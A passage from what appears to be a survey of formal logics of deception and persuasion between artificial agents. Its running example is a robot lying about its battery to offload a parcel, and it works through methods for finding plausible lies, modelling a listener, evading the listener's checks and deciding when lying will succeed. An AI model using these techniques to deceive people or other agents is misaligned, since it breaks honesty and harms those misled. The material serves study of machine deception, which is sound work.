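| Benevolent | A believes that if B believes ψ, the result will be good for B | An atheist philosopher who tells people that moral behaviour will get them into heaven |
| Reckless | A knows neither that the result will be good for B nor that it will be bad | Boris Johnson's promise that Brexit would bring money for the health service, made, in their view, without knowing or caring whether Brexit was good for Britain |

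The bot's deception is malevolent because the bot knows that the drug causes addiction and that addiction is bad for John. Robot A's deception is reckless if A has never considered how the extra parcel will affect B.

These definitions do not separate the cases cleanly. The first two depend on what A believes and the third on what A knows, so if A believes but does not know that B will suffer, its deception is both malevolent and reckless. The third definition also classifies A as reckless even when A knows that the result will be neutral for B, because A then knows neither that the result will be good nor that it will be bad.

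All three labels depend on what the deceiver thinks, so a benevolent deception can still do harm. In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) treat motive and outcome separately. They use a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Pablo, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, lies about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is with his family. He first tells his interrogators that Ramon is in Madrid, which protects Ramon. When they press him, he says Ramon is in the cemetery. By bad luck Ramon is there, and the lie leads to his death. Pablo's motive is the same both times. Both lies are permissible under a moral theory based on expected results, but only the first is permissible under one based on actual results.

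Pablo wants to help Ramon, but he is lying to someone else. The definitions in Bonnet and colleagues' logic depend only on what happens to the listener. If A lied to B because it believed this was best for the team, but also believed it was bad for B, the lie would count as malevolent.

### Where the falsehood can sit

A's lie is about the present state of its battery, whereas the bot's is about what the drug will do. The scheme for practical arguments introduced earlier, which runs from circumstances to value, covers both. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) lists four statements that must be true for such an argument to be valid, and A could lie about any of them.

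| What must be true | A false claim that A could make |
|---|---|
| The circumstances are as described | "My battery is nearly empty." |
| The action will have the stated consequences | "You can take this and still finish on time." |
| The consequences achieve the goal | "Leaving it at the loading dock counts as delivering it." |
| The goal promotes the value | "Getting it today will make a difference to the customer." |

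Atkinson and colleagues treat a dispute about the first, second or fourth statement as one about what is true, which the parties may be able to settle by investigating. A dispute about the third is about representation, and the robots could settle it by agreeing on what "deliver" means. In Bonnet and colleagues' logic, all these lies work the same way, by changing which futures B takes seriously.

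A could also appeal to B's values, but a lie about the facts has an advantage. *Value-based Argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon) describes frameworks in which each argument promotes a value and each audience ranks the values. An attack on an argument fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. When A tries to persuade B, B's ranking counts. Arguments about facts get the value "truth", which every audience must rank first, because otherwise people could reject any fact they disliked. A false claim gets the same top rank if B takes it for a fact.

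Atkinson and colleagues give an example in which software agents discuss a patient at risk of blood clots. An agent called Kay proposes doing nothing, to save money, on the assumption that the patient's blood platelets are not especially sticky. Another agent, Jay, replies that the platelets are especially sticky. An audience that cared more about cost than safety could dismiss Jay's other arguments, which concern safety, but no audience can dismiss this one. The framework would give the same result if Jay had made up the claim about the platelets.

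Still, a lie helps only if it counters the listener's reason for refusing. Suppose B objects that the parcel will make its own round late, and ranks punctuality above helping others. The story about the battery doesn't answer that objection. A would instead need a false claim about consequences, such as that B has twenty minutes to spare. To choose that lie, A would first have to find out what B cares about.

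### Strategic deception in the Cognitive Event Calculus

In *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, Fowler, Thieme and Licato include the action in their definition of deception. They use the Cognitive Event Calculus, a logic of events, beliefs and intentions in which every formula has a time. Conclusions in this logic follow from rules of inference, not from comparing possible futures. An agent is strategically deceptive if it pursues a goal by getting another agent to believe a claim that is false and that the deceiver believes is false, and does so by getting that agent to believe another falsehood that leads to the first.

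Their example is a robot that guards a school's research lab, has the key, and is under instructions to avoid conflict. A thief asks to be let in. The robot wants the thief to believe that it doesn't have the key, so it says that it gave the key to the building's secretary. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The robot believes that it has the key and intends to deceive the thief.
2. Both of them believe that if the robot has no key, the thief will stop asking.
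3. The robot says that it gave the key to the secretary.
4. The thief accepts this because it is consistent with everything the thief already believes.
5. The thief forms the intention to stop asking, and does so.

Fowler and colleagues also ran the proof in an automatic reasoning program.

In the lab example, belief leads to action through an assumption (step 2) and a rule that turns such a belief into an intention. Bonnet and colleagues instead derive the action from the listener's options and preferences, so their logic can also show why the same lie leads an optimist to act but not a pessimist. Fowler and colleagues, however, separate the lie that the speaker tells from the false conclusion it wants the listener to draw. For example, robot A could say that it had been out since dawn without charging, and leave B to work out that A's battery was low.

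According to Fowler and colleagues, strategic deception can fail in three ways. The listener may stop trusting the speaker because the statement conflicts with its beliefs, irrationally reject a statement that fits its beliefs, or believe everything and still not act as the speaker intended. In the last case, Bonnet and colleagues would say that the speaker had deceived the listener without influencing it. The two definitions also differ in the broken gauge example. If A's battery really is low, A has not strategically deceived B, because strategic deception requires a false belief.

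### What the logic leaves out

Bonnet and colleagues note that their definition captures only successful deception. It is even narrower, because A must know in advance that B will believe the message, and no other agent may be in a position to prevent it. If a third robot could have interrupted to say that it had just seen A on the charger, A has not deceived B under the definition, even if the third robot kept quiet and B believed A. The definition also excludes a speaker who lies without knowing whether the listener will believe it, whether or not the lie works.

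The logic also doesn't separate what A aims at from what A only foresees. *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) had already raised this problem with an earlier logic of the same family. In its example, a driver crashes a car on purpose to claim the insurance, and kills somebody. The driver's action guaranteed the death, which was not bound to happen otherwise, so that logic treats the death as deliberate. The 2021 definitions add that the agent must know what it is bringing about, which excludes unforeseen effects but not foreseen side effects. If A knows that its story will also make B believe, wrongly, that the chargers are out of order, A has by these definitions deceived B about the chargers, even if A has no interest in what B thinks of them.

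Leturc and Bonnet's solution was to use a separate operator for deliberate effects. They use it to define a credible lie, in which A believes that ψ is false and deliberately brings it about that B believes ψ and does not know that A believes otherwise. They define manipulation as deliberately getting someone to act while making sure the victim doesn't know it. But their logic has no rules for how agents choose actions, so it can represent that B acts on the lie but not explain why.

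Belief in Bonnet and colleagues' logic has no degrees, and they leave graded belief to future work. This matters most when B half believes A. Under the optimistic rule, B is free to leave the parcel if it takes seriously even one future in which A's battery is fine, because leaving might then turn out well. Suppose instead that B weighed probabilities, counting a good future as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a bad one as −1, and thought that taking the parcel was worth 0.4 on average, whatever the state of A's battery. If B gave probability *q* to the battery being nearly empty, leaving the parcel would be worth 1 − *q*. B would take the parcel whenever *q* was above 0.6, so A's lie could succeed even if B still had considerable doubts about it.

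## What makes a false justification plausible, and how does a speaker find one?

Robot A would rather not carry a parcel, so it wants B to conclude φ ("taking the parcel is best for the team"). To find a reason to give B, A works backward from φ to a statement that would lead B to that conclusion. Logicians call this abduction. *Abductive Logic Programs with Penalization* describes it as roughly the inverse of modus ponens, the rule that derives φ from ψ and ψ → φ. Abduction is usually used to explain things, as when a doctor works back from a patient's symptoms to a disease that would cause them.

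The doctor wants an explanation that is true. A only needs a statement that passes two tests, both of which concern B's beliefs:

1. Together with what B already believes, the statement entails φ.
2. The statement is consistent with what B already believes.

"My battery is nearly empty" passes both tests. "My battery is an old model" passes only the second, because B draws no conclusion from it. "The aisle ahead of me is blocked" might pass the first, but it fails the second if B has just driven down that aisle. So far, "plausible" has meant passing the second test. Neither test depends on the real state of A's battery, so the search can produce a true reason or a false one.

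A speaker can also search for a false justification by working on arguments. *Abduction and Dialogical Proof in Argumentation and Logic Programming* (2014) treats abduction as finding changes to an argumentation framework that would get a particular argument accepted. Robot A would look for an argument that defeats "A needs no help" and that B cannot attack, such as the battery story.

### Supplying a conclusion or hiding an explanation

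Sakama (2011), in *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction*, distinguishes two ways of misleading a reasoner. Deductive dishonesty leads the listener to deduce a wrong conclusion, while abductive dishonesty keeps the listener from finding a correct explanation. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010), in *A logical account of lying*, had already divided lies in a similar way, also calling the two kinds offensive and defensive.

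A's false claim that its battery is nearly empty can both lead B to conclude that it should take the parcel and explain A's behavior. Suppose B has noticed A standing idle next to a loaded rack and is wondering why. The correct explanation is that A doesn't want the parcel, but the battery claim gives B another explanation that fits, and B has no particular reason to look further.

Sakama uses a broader form of abduction, called extended abduction, to cover lying, bullshitting and withholding information together. Ordinary abduction looks only for statements to add so that a conclusion follows. Extended abduction can also remove statements, and can look for changes that stop a conclusion from following. This makes it well suited to withholding. For example, if B believes that a robot that has just been at the charger needs no help, A's best move may be not to mention having been there.

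### A seller that prefers to be honest

Sakama, Son and Pontelli (2011), in *A Logical Formulation for Negotiation Among Dishonest Agents*, turned this kind of search into a working program. Each agent has fixed rules and a set of hypotheses it may add to them. To reach a goal, it looks for hypotheses that make the goal follow without a contradiction. An honest agent's hypotheses are things it is willing to assume, such as that a customer will pay in cash. A dishonest agent can also use bullshit and lies, but it prefers honest hypotheses to bullshit and bullshit to lies. Any of its rules that conflict with a lie become optional, because the lie would otherwise cause a contradiction.

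In the main example, a shop sells two cameras. One is by maker C, and the seller has no idea whether it is any good. The other is by maker D, and the seller knows it is poor. The buyer wants a good camera at a discount, preferably by C. The negotiation goes as follows:

1. The seller offers the C camera, says that it is good (bullshit), and mentions a student discount.
2. The buyer is not a student.
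3. The seller offers the D camera at a discount for cash, and says that it is good (a lie).
4. The buyer doesn't want anything by D at that price.
5. The seller offers its lowest price to customers who join the mailing list.
6. The buyer agrees to join, without meaning to (more bullshit), and the deal is done.

The seller's lie works because of a gap in the buyer's knowledge. The buyer's rules allow a purchase only if the camera is good, and the buyer may assume the camera is good only if the seller has said so. Nothing the buyer knows contradicts the seller's claim.

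Sakama, Son and Pontelli also define a "deliberate" strategy, in which an agent always uses the most honest option available. A deliberate seller would start by offering the C camera without mentioning its quality. But the final offer produces a deal only if the seller has claimed that the D camera is good.

This only partly explains how an agent finds a lie, because the agent picks from a list the programmer supplies. The seller also knows nothing about the buyer's beliefs beyond a few assumptions, such as that the buyer may be a student. It learns that quality matters to the buyer from the buyer's first message. But Robot A has to speak first, so it needs some idea of what B believes before B has said anything.

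### Choosing a reason for a particular listener

A speaker can use an opponent model to track what the listener might believe. *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues* (Black and Hunter, 2015) represents this model as a list of the complete sets of statements that the listener might currently believe. The speaker asserts one statement at a time, and after each one the listener either accepts the speaker's conclusion or indicates that it is not yet convinced.

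A speaker can update the model in two ways. A "basic" speaker adds each statement it makes to every possibility on the list, since the listener has now heard it. A "smart" speaker does this too, but when the listener remains unconvinced, it also deletes every possibility in which the listener would have been convinced by now. Both give up once, according to the model, nothing they have left to say could convince the listener.

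A model like this can mislead the speaker who uses it. In one of Black and Hunter's examples, the speaker can assert *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* or *e*. The listener believes only *b*, and will accept the conclusion only if its beliefs are exactly {*a*, *b*, *c*} or {*b*, *c*, *d*}. The speaker wrongly thinks the listener believes either {*a*, *b*} or {*a*, *c*}.

| The smart speaker's move | What the listener now believes | Possibilities left after the listener's reply |
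|---|---|---|
| Opens the dialogue | {*b*} | {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*} |
| Asserts *b* | {*b*} | {*a*, *b*} |
| Asserts *c* | {*b*, *c*} | None |

With no possibilities left, the speaker gives up, although asserting *a* would have convinced the listener. A speaker that ignored its model and worked through *b*, *c* and *a* would have succeeded. But if the speaker starts with *a*, *d* and *c*, the listener ends up believing {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}, and the attempt fails because the speaker has made one argument too many.

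Black and Hunter mention other ways to build such models. Rienstra and colleagues add to the model the arguments an opponent puts forward or receives. Hadjinikolis and colleagues estimate how likely an opponent is to know one argument if it has asserted another. For instance, if B complains about the queue at the charger, it probably also knows who has been in the queue.

Black and Hunter's speaker asserts only what it believes, but a liar could use the same method by also considering statements it doesn't believe. Suppose A doesn't know whether B saw it leave the charger. A's model of B then includes both possibilities, and the battery story is plausible only if B didn't see A leave. If B also believes that a robot with a sticking wheel should hand over its load, "my wheel is sticking" would work in both cases. It is therefore the safer lie, even if B probably didn't see A leave.

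In this model, the listener adds whatever it hears to its beliefs, so a speaker whose picture of the listener includes the truth at the start can keep it accurate. If B might disbelieve A, A can't just add ψ to its picture of B after saying it. Sarkadi and colleagues handle this by making the listener's trust part of the speaker's theory of mind. Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, define both suspicious and dishonest arguments with a predicted opponent model, although they use "deception" to mean hiding what one knows.

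### A better explanation than the listener's own

Consistency is a weak test, because B may know nothing that rules out a low battery and still have a better explanation for what it has seen. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) gives a stricter test for cases where speaker and listener have the same data and the speaker offers a new interpretation. The listener adopts the speaker's explanation if it makes the data at least as probable as the listener's own explanation does. The listener then updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, as if the new explanation were true.

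Suppose B has seen A stand still for ten minutes. B thinks that 10 per cent of robots have a low battery, and that traffic holds up any robot for that long 20 per cent of the time, whatever the state of its battery. If traffic explains the delay, the delay is not evidence about A's battery, so B's estimate of the chance that it is low stays at 10 per cent.

A now says, falsely, "I always stop like this when my battery is low, and only one time in nine otherwise." If that were so, the probability of seeing A stand still would be

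0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2,

which is as good as B's own explanation, so B adopts it. By Bayes's rule, the probability that A's battery is low is now 0.1/0.2, or 50 per cent.

A can't do better than that by exaggerating. If it claimed that it *never* stops like this unless its battery is low, then B's observation would have had a probability of only 0.1. B's own explanation fits better, so B would reject A's. In general, the belief that A can induce has an upper limit:

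B's new probability for ψ ≤ B's old probability for ψ ÷ the probability of the data under B's own explanation.

This follows from Bayes's rule. The new probability of ψ is its old probability multiplied by the probability of the data if ψ is true, then divided by the overall probability of the data. The multiplier can't be more than 1, and the divisor can't be less than the figure B's own explanation gives, or B wouldn't have adopted A's explanation.

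This lie would fail with the earlier figures, because B needed to be more than 60 per cent sure of a low battery before it would take the parcel. But if B thought that traffic caused such stops only 10 per cent of the time, the limit would rise to 100 per cent and A could persuade B by saying "never", because a listener is easier to persuade when it can't easily explain what it has seen.

A's lie here is about when it stops, and B works out the rest. The test measures only how well an explanation fits, so B doesn't account for A wanting to get rid of a parcel. B also doesn't come up with its own explanations. If it thought of "A is idle because it doesn't want the parcel", it might find that this fits better than anything A could offer.

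### Adjusting the truth until it satisfies the rules

Sometimes a listener says in advance what would persuade it. In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012), the listener announces a set of rules, called a codex, and commits to accepting any speaker whose description of the facts satisfies them. The speaker knows the facts and may lie about them, but isn't good at inventing lies. It starts from the truth, sees which rule the truth breaks, and changes its description as that rule requires.

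Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, reproduce a rule set of this kind with three variables. The variables have no particular meaning there, but they can be about the robots:

- v₁: the parcel is urgent.
- v₂: another robot is closer than B.
- v₃: A's battery is charged.

A profile lists the three values in order, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A's true profile is 001: the parcel is not urgent, no other robot is closer, and the battery is charged. B announces six rules:

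1. v₁ ∧ v₂ → v₃
2. v₂ ∧ ¬v₃ → v₁
3. ¬v₁ ∧ ¬v₂ → ¬v₃
4. ¬v₁ ∧ v₂ → ¬v₃
5. ¬v₂ ∧ v₃ → ¬v₁
6. v₁ ∧ v₃ → ¬v₂

Only 000 and 100 satisfy all six, so B will help if no other robot is closer and A's battery is not charged, whether or not the parcel is urgent. The table shows what happens to a speaker with each true profile.

| True profile | Rule it breaks | What the speaker changes | Resulting claim | B's response |
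|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | None | Nothing | 000 | Accepts |
| 100 | None | Nothing | 100 | Accepts |
| 001 | 3 | v₃ | 000 | Accepts |
| 010 | 2 | v₁ | 110 | Refuses |
| 011 | 4 | v₃ | 010 | Refuses |
| 101 | 5 | v₁ | 001 | Refuses |
| 110 | 1 | v₃ | 111 | Refuses |
| 111 | 6 | v₂ | 101 | Refuses |

A's true profile breaks rule 3, which requires an uncharged battery if the parcel is not urgent and no other robot is closer. So A changes v₃ by claiming that its battery is not charged, and gets B's help. Rule 1 leads a speaker at 110 to claim that its battery is charged, but the resulting profile, 111, breaks rule 6.

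B could have expressed the same policy more simply, with v₁ → ¬v₂, ¬v₁ → ¬v₂, v₁ → ¬v₃ and ¬v₁ → ¬v₃. These rules also accept only 000 and 100, but every dishonest speaker can satisfy them. This is because the model lets a speaker change several values at once, as long as the "if" part of each rule it relies on is true both before and after the change. In the simple version, the "if" parts mention only urgency, so a speaker can change the other two values freely. In the six-rule version, every rule mentions all three variables, so a speaker can change only one value at a time.

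Conradie and colleagues give another set of six rules, under which no liar succeeds. The rules accept 000 and 111. They lead a speaker at 100 to 110, and further corrections would lead the speaker to 010, 011, 001, 101 and back to 100.

B can't enforce some policies this way. Suppose B wanted to accept all speakers for whom exactly one of the three statements is true (100, 010 and 001), and no others. If B accepts all three profiles when a speaker declares them, it has to refuse 000, so 000 must break some rule. But changing any one value in 000 turns it into an accepted profile. A different problem arises if B accepts only some of the three profiles.

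Adding a second speaker can solve this. Conradie and colleagues describe another model by Glazer and Rubinstein, in which two speakers, Pro and Con, compete for a prize. Pro deserves it if exactly one of the three statements is true, and Con deserves it otherwise. The listener gives each speaker a separate list of rules, and a liar may now make several corrections in a row. If the true profile is 110, Con tells the truth, while Pro's rules lead it through 111 and 101 to 100. The listener hears 110 from Con and 100 from Pro. If the truth had been 100, Con's rules would have led it to claim 000, so Con must be telling the truth. Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) replaced the announced rules with a questionnaire of yes/no questions.

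The protection in all these cases depends on speakers being poor liars, which is a reasonable assumption about people filling in forms but less so about software. A program given the six rules could check all eight profiles and declare 000 whatever the truth was. Even a speaker that only made repeated corrections would reach 000, going from 110 through 111, 101 and 001.

### Reasoning back from a claim to the facts

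Conradie and colleagues add that even a clever liar has to take account of what the listener already knows. They take the idea from the way the biblical historian Baruch Halpern reads the boasts of the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser. When such a king claims to have conquered a territory, Halpern asks what is the least he could have done to be able to say so. He may only have burned a field. The king could exaggerate a campaign, but he couldn't invent one that his audience knew had never happened.

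The formal version replaces the codex with a relation between the true facts and the claims they might prompt. The speaker tells the truth if the truth serves the speaker's purpose or if no available claim does. Otherwise, it makes a claim that serves its purpose. A listener who knows the relation can work backwards from a claim to all the facts that could have prompted it.

In the robots' rule set, only the profiles 000 and 001 lead to the claim 000. If B hears 000 and reasons back, it can conclude that no other robot is closer and that the parcel isn't urgent, but it can't tell whether A's battery is charged. No liar's correction leads to the claim 100, so if B hears 100, it concludes that 100 is true.

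A can exploit this. If it knows how B reasons, it will claim 100 instead of 000, and so add a second falsehood, that the parcel is urgent. B would have doubted the smaller lie but believes the bigger one, because a simple liar would never have told it. Conradie and colleagues set out the possibilities as a series of levels:

| Speaker | Listener | Result when A's true profile is 001 |
|---|---|---|
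| Follows the relation | Believes what it hears | A claims 000 and B believes it |
| Knows that B believes what it hears | Believes what it hears | A claims 000 or 100 and B believes it |
| Follows the relation | Reasons back | A claims 000 and B is unsure about the battery |
| Knows that B reasons back | Reasons back, and takes A for a simple liar | A claims 100 and B believes it |
| Knows that B reasons back | Knows that A knows this | B can't work out the truth from A's claim |

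### Claims that look too embarrassing to be false

Longer exchanges give a speaker more opportunities to mislead, because the listener has to learn what the speaker wants it to believe, and the speaker can influence what it learns. Conradie and colleagues analyse a story from Amsterdam around 1950. A bank director unexpectedly invited a customer to lunch, a businessman who supplied textiles to clothing firms. The director asked his opinion of the economic climate, which was odd, since the bank surely knew more about it than he did. The director then mentioned in passing that one of the businessman's important customers was doing very well. The businessman said he was going to wash his hands, but ran out to phone his office and told them to stop all deliveries to that firm and reclaim what they had already delivered. Two weeks later the firm went bankrupt. The bank was its main creditor and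 had first claim on any stock the firm held.

In the formal version, an ordinary businessman has learned from earlier dealings that the bank likes to appear well informed. At lunch the banker appears uninformed. The ordinary businessman reasons that the banker would admit this only if he had to, so he concludes that the banker is being candid and believes the rest of what he says, including the remark about the firm. The businessman in the story instead assumes that the banker is acting strategically. A lunch and some prestige are a lot for the bank to give up, and the remark about the firm is the only claim he cannot check. He concludes that the bank gave them up to make him believe the remark, and that the opposite is true.

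Halpern reads the biblical story of King David in a similar way. Its author defends David against one suspicion after another, then describes in detail how he seduced Bathsheba and arranged the death of her husband, Uriah. After this confession, readers don't expect the author to be hiding anything worse. Halpern suspects the confession was meant to keep them from wondering whether Solomon, Bathsheba's son and David's successor, was really Uriah's child.

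Robot A could use the same method. If A has spent weeks telling B how carefully it manages its charging, it might say, "I forgot to charge last night, and my battery is nearly empty." The embarrassment makes the claim more plausible, because B can see why A would hide such a mistake but not why A would invent one.

Like the businessman, B could protect itself by believing the opposite of any uncheckable claim that comes with a damaging admission. But a robot that really had forgotten to charge would send the same message, and under that rule B would leave it to run out of power in the aisle. B would need a more sophisticated rule, which Conradie and colleagues say might treat different claims differently.

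## How does the listener's prior attitude to the speaker decide the outcome?

When robot A says "my battery is nearly empty", robot B may doubt the claim because of what it knows about the battery or about A. B might trust A completely but reject the claim because it has just seen A leave the charger. Or B might think a low battery quite likely but distrust anything A says when A has a parcel to get rid of. Researchers use the words "credulous" and "sceptical" with different meanings, sometimes for an attitude to the statement and sometimes for an attitude to the speaker.

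### When the listener already believes the opposite

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) uses a logic of lying to distinguish three kinds of listener by how they respond to a statement they had thought false. Suppose B believes that A's battery is not nearly empty (¬ψ), and A then says that it is nearly empty (ψ).

| Listener | What B now believes about the battery | What B now believes about A |
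|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Both ψ and ¬ψ | Everything, contradictions included |
| Sceptical | Still ¬ψ | A honestly believes ψ but is mistaken |
| Revising | ψ | A honestly believes ψ |

The credulous listener adds whatever it hears to its beliefs. In this logic, an agent with contradictory beliefs believes every statement, so B now believes both that it should take the parcel and that it shouldn't. The logic can't be used to predict what B would do next.

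The revising listener avoids this by ranking the situations it considers possible and believing whatever is true in the most plausible ones. When A says ψ, B puts the situations in which A is telling the truth first, those in which A is bluffing second and those in which A is lying last, but discards none of them. Van Ditmarsch's examples of extreme belief come from the film *The Invention of Lying*, set in a world where nobody has ever lied. In one, a man tells a bank clerk that he has $800 in his account. Her screen shows $300, but she decides that the records must be wrong, apologises and pays him the $800.

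The sceptical listener rejects A's statement but not A, because it concludes that A has made an honest mistake. A speaker that lies about its truthfulness wants this response.

A sceptical listener can learn from a lie it doesn't believe. Van Ditmarsch uses a riddle in which Anne and Bill each receive a whole number, zero or above, and know that their numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says, falsely, that she knows Bill's number. She could know it only if she had 0, because Bill would then have to have 1. Bill knows that she has 2 or 4, so he doesn't believe her. But if she had 4, Bill would have 3 or 5, and she would know that he couldn't believe her either way. With 2, she could hope that he had 1 and would believe her. Her lie therefore gives Bill a reason to think that she has 2. Similarly, if A claims a low battery after B has watched it leave the charger, B might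 work out that A didn't notice B watching.

These three listeners differ only if they already believe ¬ψ. If B has no view about the battery, all three believe A.

### When the listener weighs arguments

The same thing happens with listeners that compare arguments. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, give every belief a strength, and an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. One argument undercuts another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's premises. As in Sklar and colleagues' model, an acceptable argument is one that survives whatever undercuts it, but here it can also survive by being stronger. The three listeners are as follows:

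- A *credulous* listener accepts a statement if there is any argument for it.
- A *cautious* listener accepts a statement if there is an argument for it and no stronger argument for its negation.
- A *sceptical* listener accepts a statement if there is an acceptable argument for it.

Suppose A says its battery is nearly empty because it has been out since dawn without charging. Suppose also that A's word is the weakest kind of evidence B has.

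| What else B has to go on | Credulous | Cautious | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| A reliable report that A's battery is full | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| A clear memory of seeing A at the charger at nine, but no idea how long it stayed | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| A fairly reliable report that A's battery is full, and better evidence that the report is out of date | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |

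In the third row, B can refute A's reason but has no argument that the battery is full. The cautious listener looks only for arguments about the battery, so it misses the flaw in A's reason. In the fourth row, the cautious listener refuses because of a report that B itself has grounds to reject. Parsons and colleagues prove that, in general, a credulous listener accepts everything that either of the other two listeners accepts, but each of those two accepts some statements that the other refuses.

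A false but plausible justification belongs in the first row, where all three listeners accept it. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002), in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, had already proved that in a simple question-and-answer dialogue, a credulous listener accepts anything the speaker asserts if the speaker has an argument for it. Requiring an argument offers little protection against an agent like Sklar and colleagues' liar, which keeps a stock of false statements to argue from.

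Parsons and colleagues assume that both agents agree on how strong each belief is. They mention that an agent could instead adjust its beliefs to the reliability of its acquaintances, which would let B give A's word less weight than another robot's. But this would change nothing in the first row, because strength matters in their system only when arguments conflict, and B would accept even the weakest argument if nothing opposed it. For B to resist a plausible lie, its distrust of A has to count against the claim even when B has no evidence about the battery.

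The simplest way for a listener to avoid being deceived would be to believe nothing that anyone says. In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues contrast believing every statement with believing none. They study the second attitude through Liar's Dice, a game whose rules allow players to say anything, and point out that a listener who believes nothing also stops believing the truth. If B believed nothing, it would never carry a parcel because of a lie, but it would also leave A stranded whenever A's battery really was low.

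### A speaker that estimates its chances

Between these extremes, a listener can partly trust a speaker, and the speaker can take that level of trust into account before deciding whether to lie. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) represents both the listener's trust and the speaker's reasoning about it. In the paper, "deception" means the speaker's intention to make the listener believe something the speaker thinks is false, in order to achieve a further goal. It is "successful deception" if the listener comes to believe it.

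Their dialogue begins with a question, so suppose that B asks A whether its battery is nearly empty. A believes that it isn't, and that taking the parcel is not best for the team. But A wants B to believe φ ("taking the parcel is best for the team"), and believes that B accepts ψ → φ. A then reasons as follows:

1. A imagines answering "no". It assumes that B would believe the answer, and finds nothing in its model of B that leads from a full battery to φ. This answer won't work.
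2. A imagines answering "yes". B would believe ψ, combine it with ψ → φ, and conclude φ. This is the answer A is looking for.
3. A estimates the chance that the lie will succeed.
4. If the estimate is high enough for a speaker of its kind, A lies. Otherwise it tells the truth.

The estimate is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

success = trust × skill × confidence

Trust is how much B trusts A's answer. Skill is how well A can judge B's trust, and confidence is how sure A is of its model of B. Sarkadi and colleagues take all three as given and do not say how an agent would work them out.

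There are two kinds of speaker and two kinds of listener:

- A *reckless* speaker lies if it estimates the chance of success at 0.25 or more.
- A *cautious* speaker lies only if it estimates the chance at 0.75 or more.
- A *credulous* listener believes an answer if its trust is 0.25 or more.
- A *sceptical* listener believes an answer only if its trust is 0.75 or more.

A listener that doesn't trust the answer believes the opposite.

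Suppose that trust is 0.4 and that skill and confidence are both 0.8. The estimate is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256, which is just enough for a reckless speaker and far too low for a cautious one. Trust of 0.4 is enough for a credulous listener but not for a sceptical one. The four pairings turn out like this:

| Speaker A | Listener B | A's answer to "Is your battery nearly empty?" | What B believes | Result |
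|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Credulous | "Yes" (a lie) | It is nearly empty | Deceived |
| Reckless | Sceptical | "Yes" (a lie) | It is not | Not deceived |
| Cautious | Credulous | "No" (true) | It is not | Not deceived |
| Cautious | Sceptical | "No" (true) | It is nearly empty | Deceived by a true answer |

In the last row, A decides that lying is too risky and tells the truth. B doesn't trust A, so it concludes that the battery must be nearly empty and that it should take the parcel. A gets what it wanted without lying, which Sarkadi and colleagues call "unintended deception". They consider this their most important result and conclude that a sceptical attitude can harm the listener.

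The effect is larger than this one example suggests. If skill and confidence stay at 0.8 and trust varies, the definitions give these results:

| B's trust in A | Reckless A, credulous B | Reckless A, sceptical B | Cautious A, credulous B | Cautious A, sceptical B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Deceived by the truth | Deceived by the truth | Deceived by the truth | Deceived by the truth |
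| 0.25 to 0.39 | Not deceived | Deceived by the truth | Not deceived | Deceived by the truth |
| 0.39 to 0.75 | Deceived by a lie | Not deceived | Not deceived | Deceived by the truth |
| 0.75 and above | Deceived by a lie | Deceived by a lie | Not deceived | Not deceived |

When B hardly trusts A, A never lies and B always ends up with the false belief. A reckless speaker fails with a sceptical listener only when trust is in the middle range, where B trusts A enough for A to try a lie but not enough to believe it. A cautious speaker with these abilities never lies, because even complete trust would give an estimate of only 0.64.

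Sarkadi and colleagues also implemented the model in Jason, a platform for programming agents, using a car dealer as their example. The dealer is reckless and the buyer is sceptical, but the buyer's trust is 0.8. The dealer estimates a 0.51 chance of success and says that an unsafe car is safe. The buyer believes the claim and concludes that it should buy the car.

The formula multiplies the listener's real level of trust by the speaker's skill at judging it, so a speaker with imperfect skill always underestimates that trust, even though a poor judge could just as easily overestimate it. Because the estimate never exceeds the real level of trust, a cautious speaker never tells a lie that fails, and neither does a reckless speaker facing a credulous listener. Any of these lies might fail if the speaker could overestimate the listener's trust.

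### Does distrust mean believing the opposite?

The cases in which B is deceived by a true answer all depend on the rule that a listener who distrusts an answer believes its negation. Sarkadi and colleagues take this rule from Interpersonal Deception Theory, an account of how people deceive each other and detect deception.

The rule makes some sense when trust is low. There are only two possible answers, so if B thinks A's answer has a 40 per cent chance of being true, it should think the opposite has a 60 per cent chance. But a sceptical B applies the same rule when its trust is 0.7. If trust is the probability that the answer is true, B then rejects an answer it considers 70 per cent likely and adopts one it considers 30 per cent likely. A credulous B makes the reverse mistake when its trust is 0.3, believing an answer it considers probably false.

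The result changes if a sceptical listener ignores an answer instead of believing its opposite. When a cautious A says that its battery is fine, a sceptical B learns nothing, has no reason to conclude φ, and leaves the parcel. Every "deceived by the truth" in the table becomes "not deceived", and the other results stay the same. So the harm comes from believing the opposite of the answer, not from scepticism alone.

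The rule also doesn't account for what A wants. B presumably distrusts A because A would like to get rid of a parcel. That gives B good reason to doubt "my battery is nearly empty", but no reason to doubt "my battery is fine", which leaves A with the parcel. The rule cannot represent this difference because it applies a single level of trust to everything A says.

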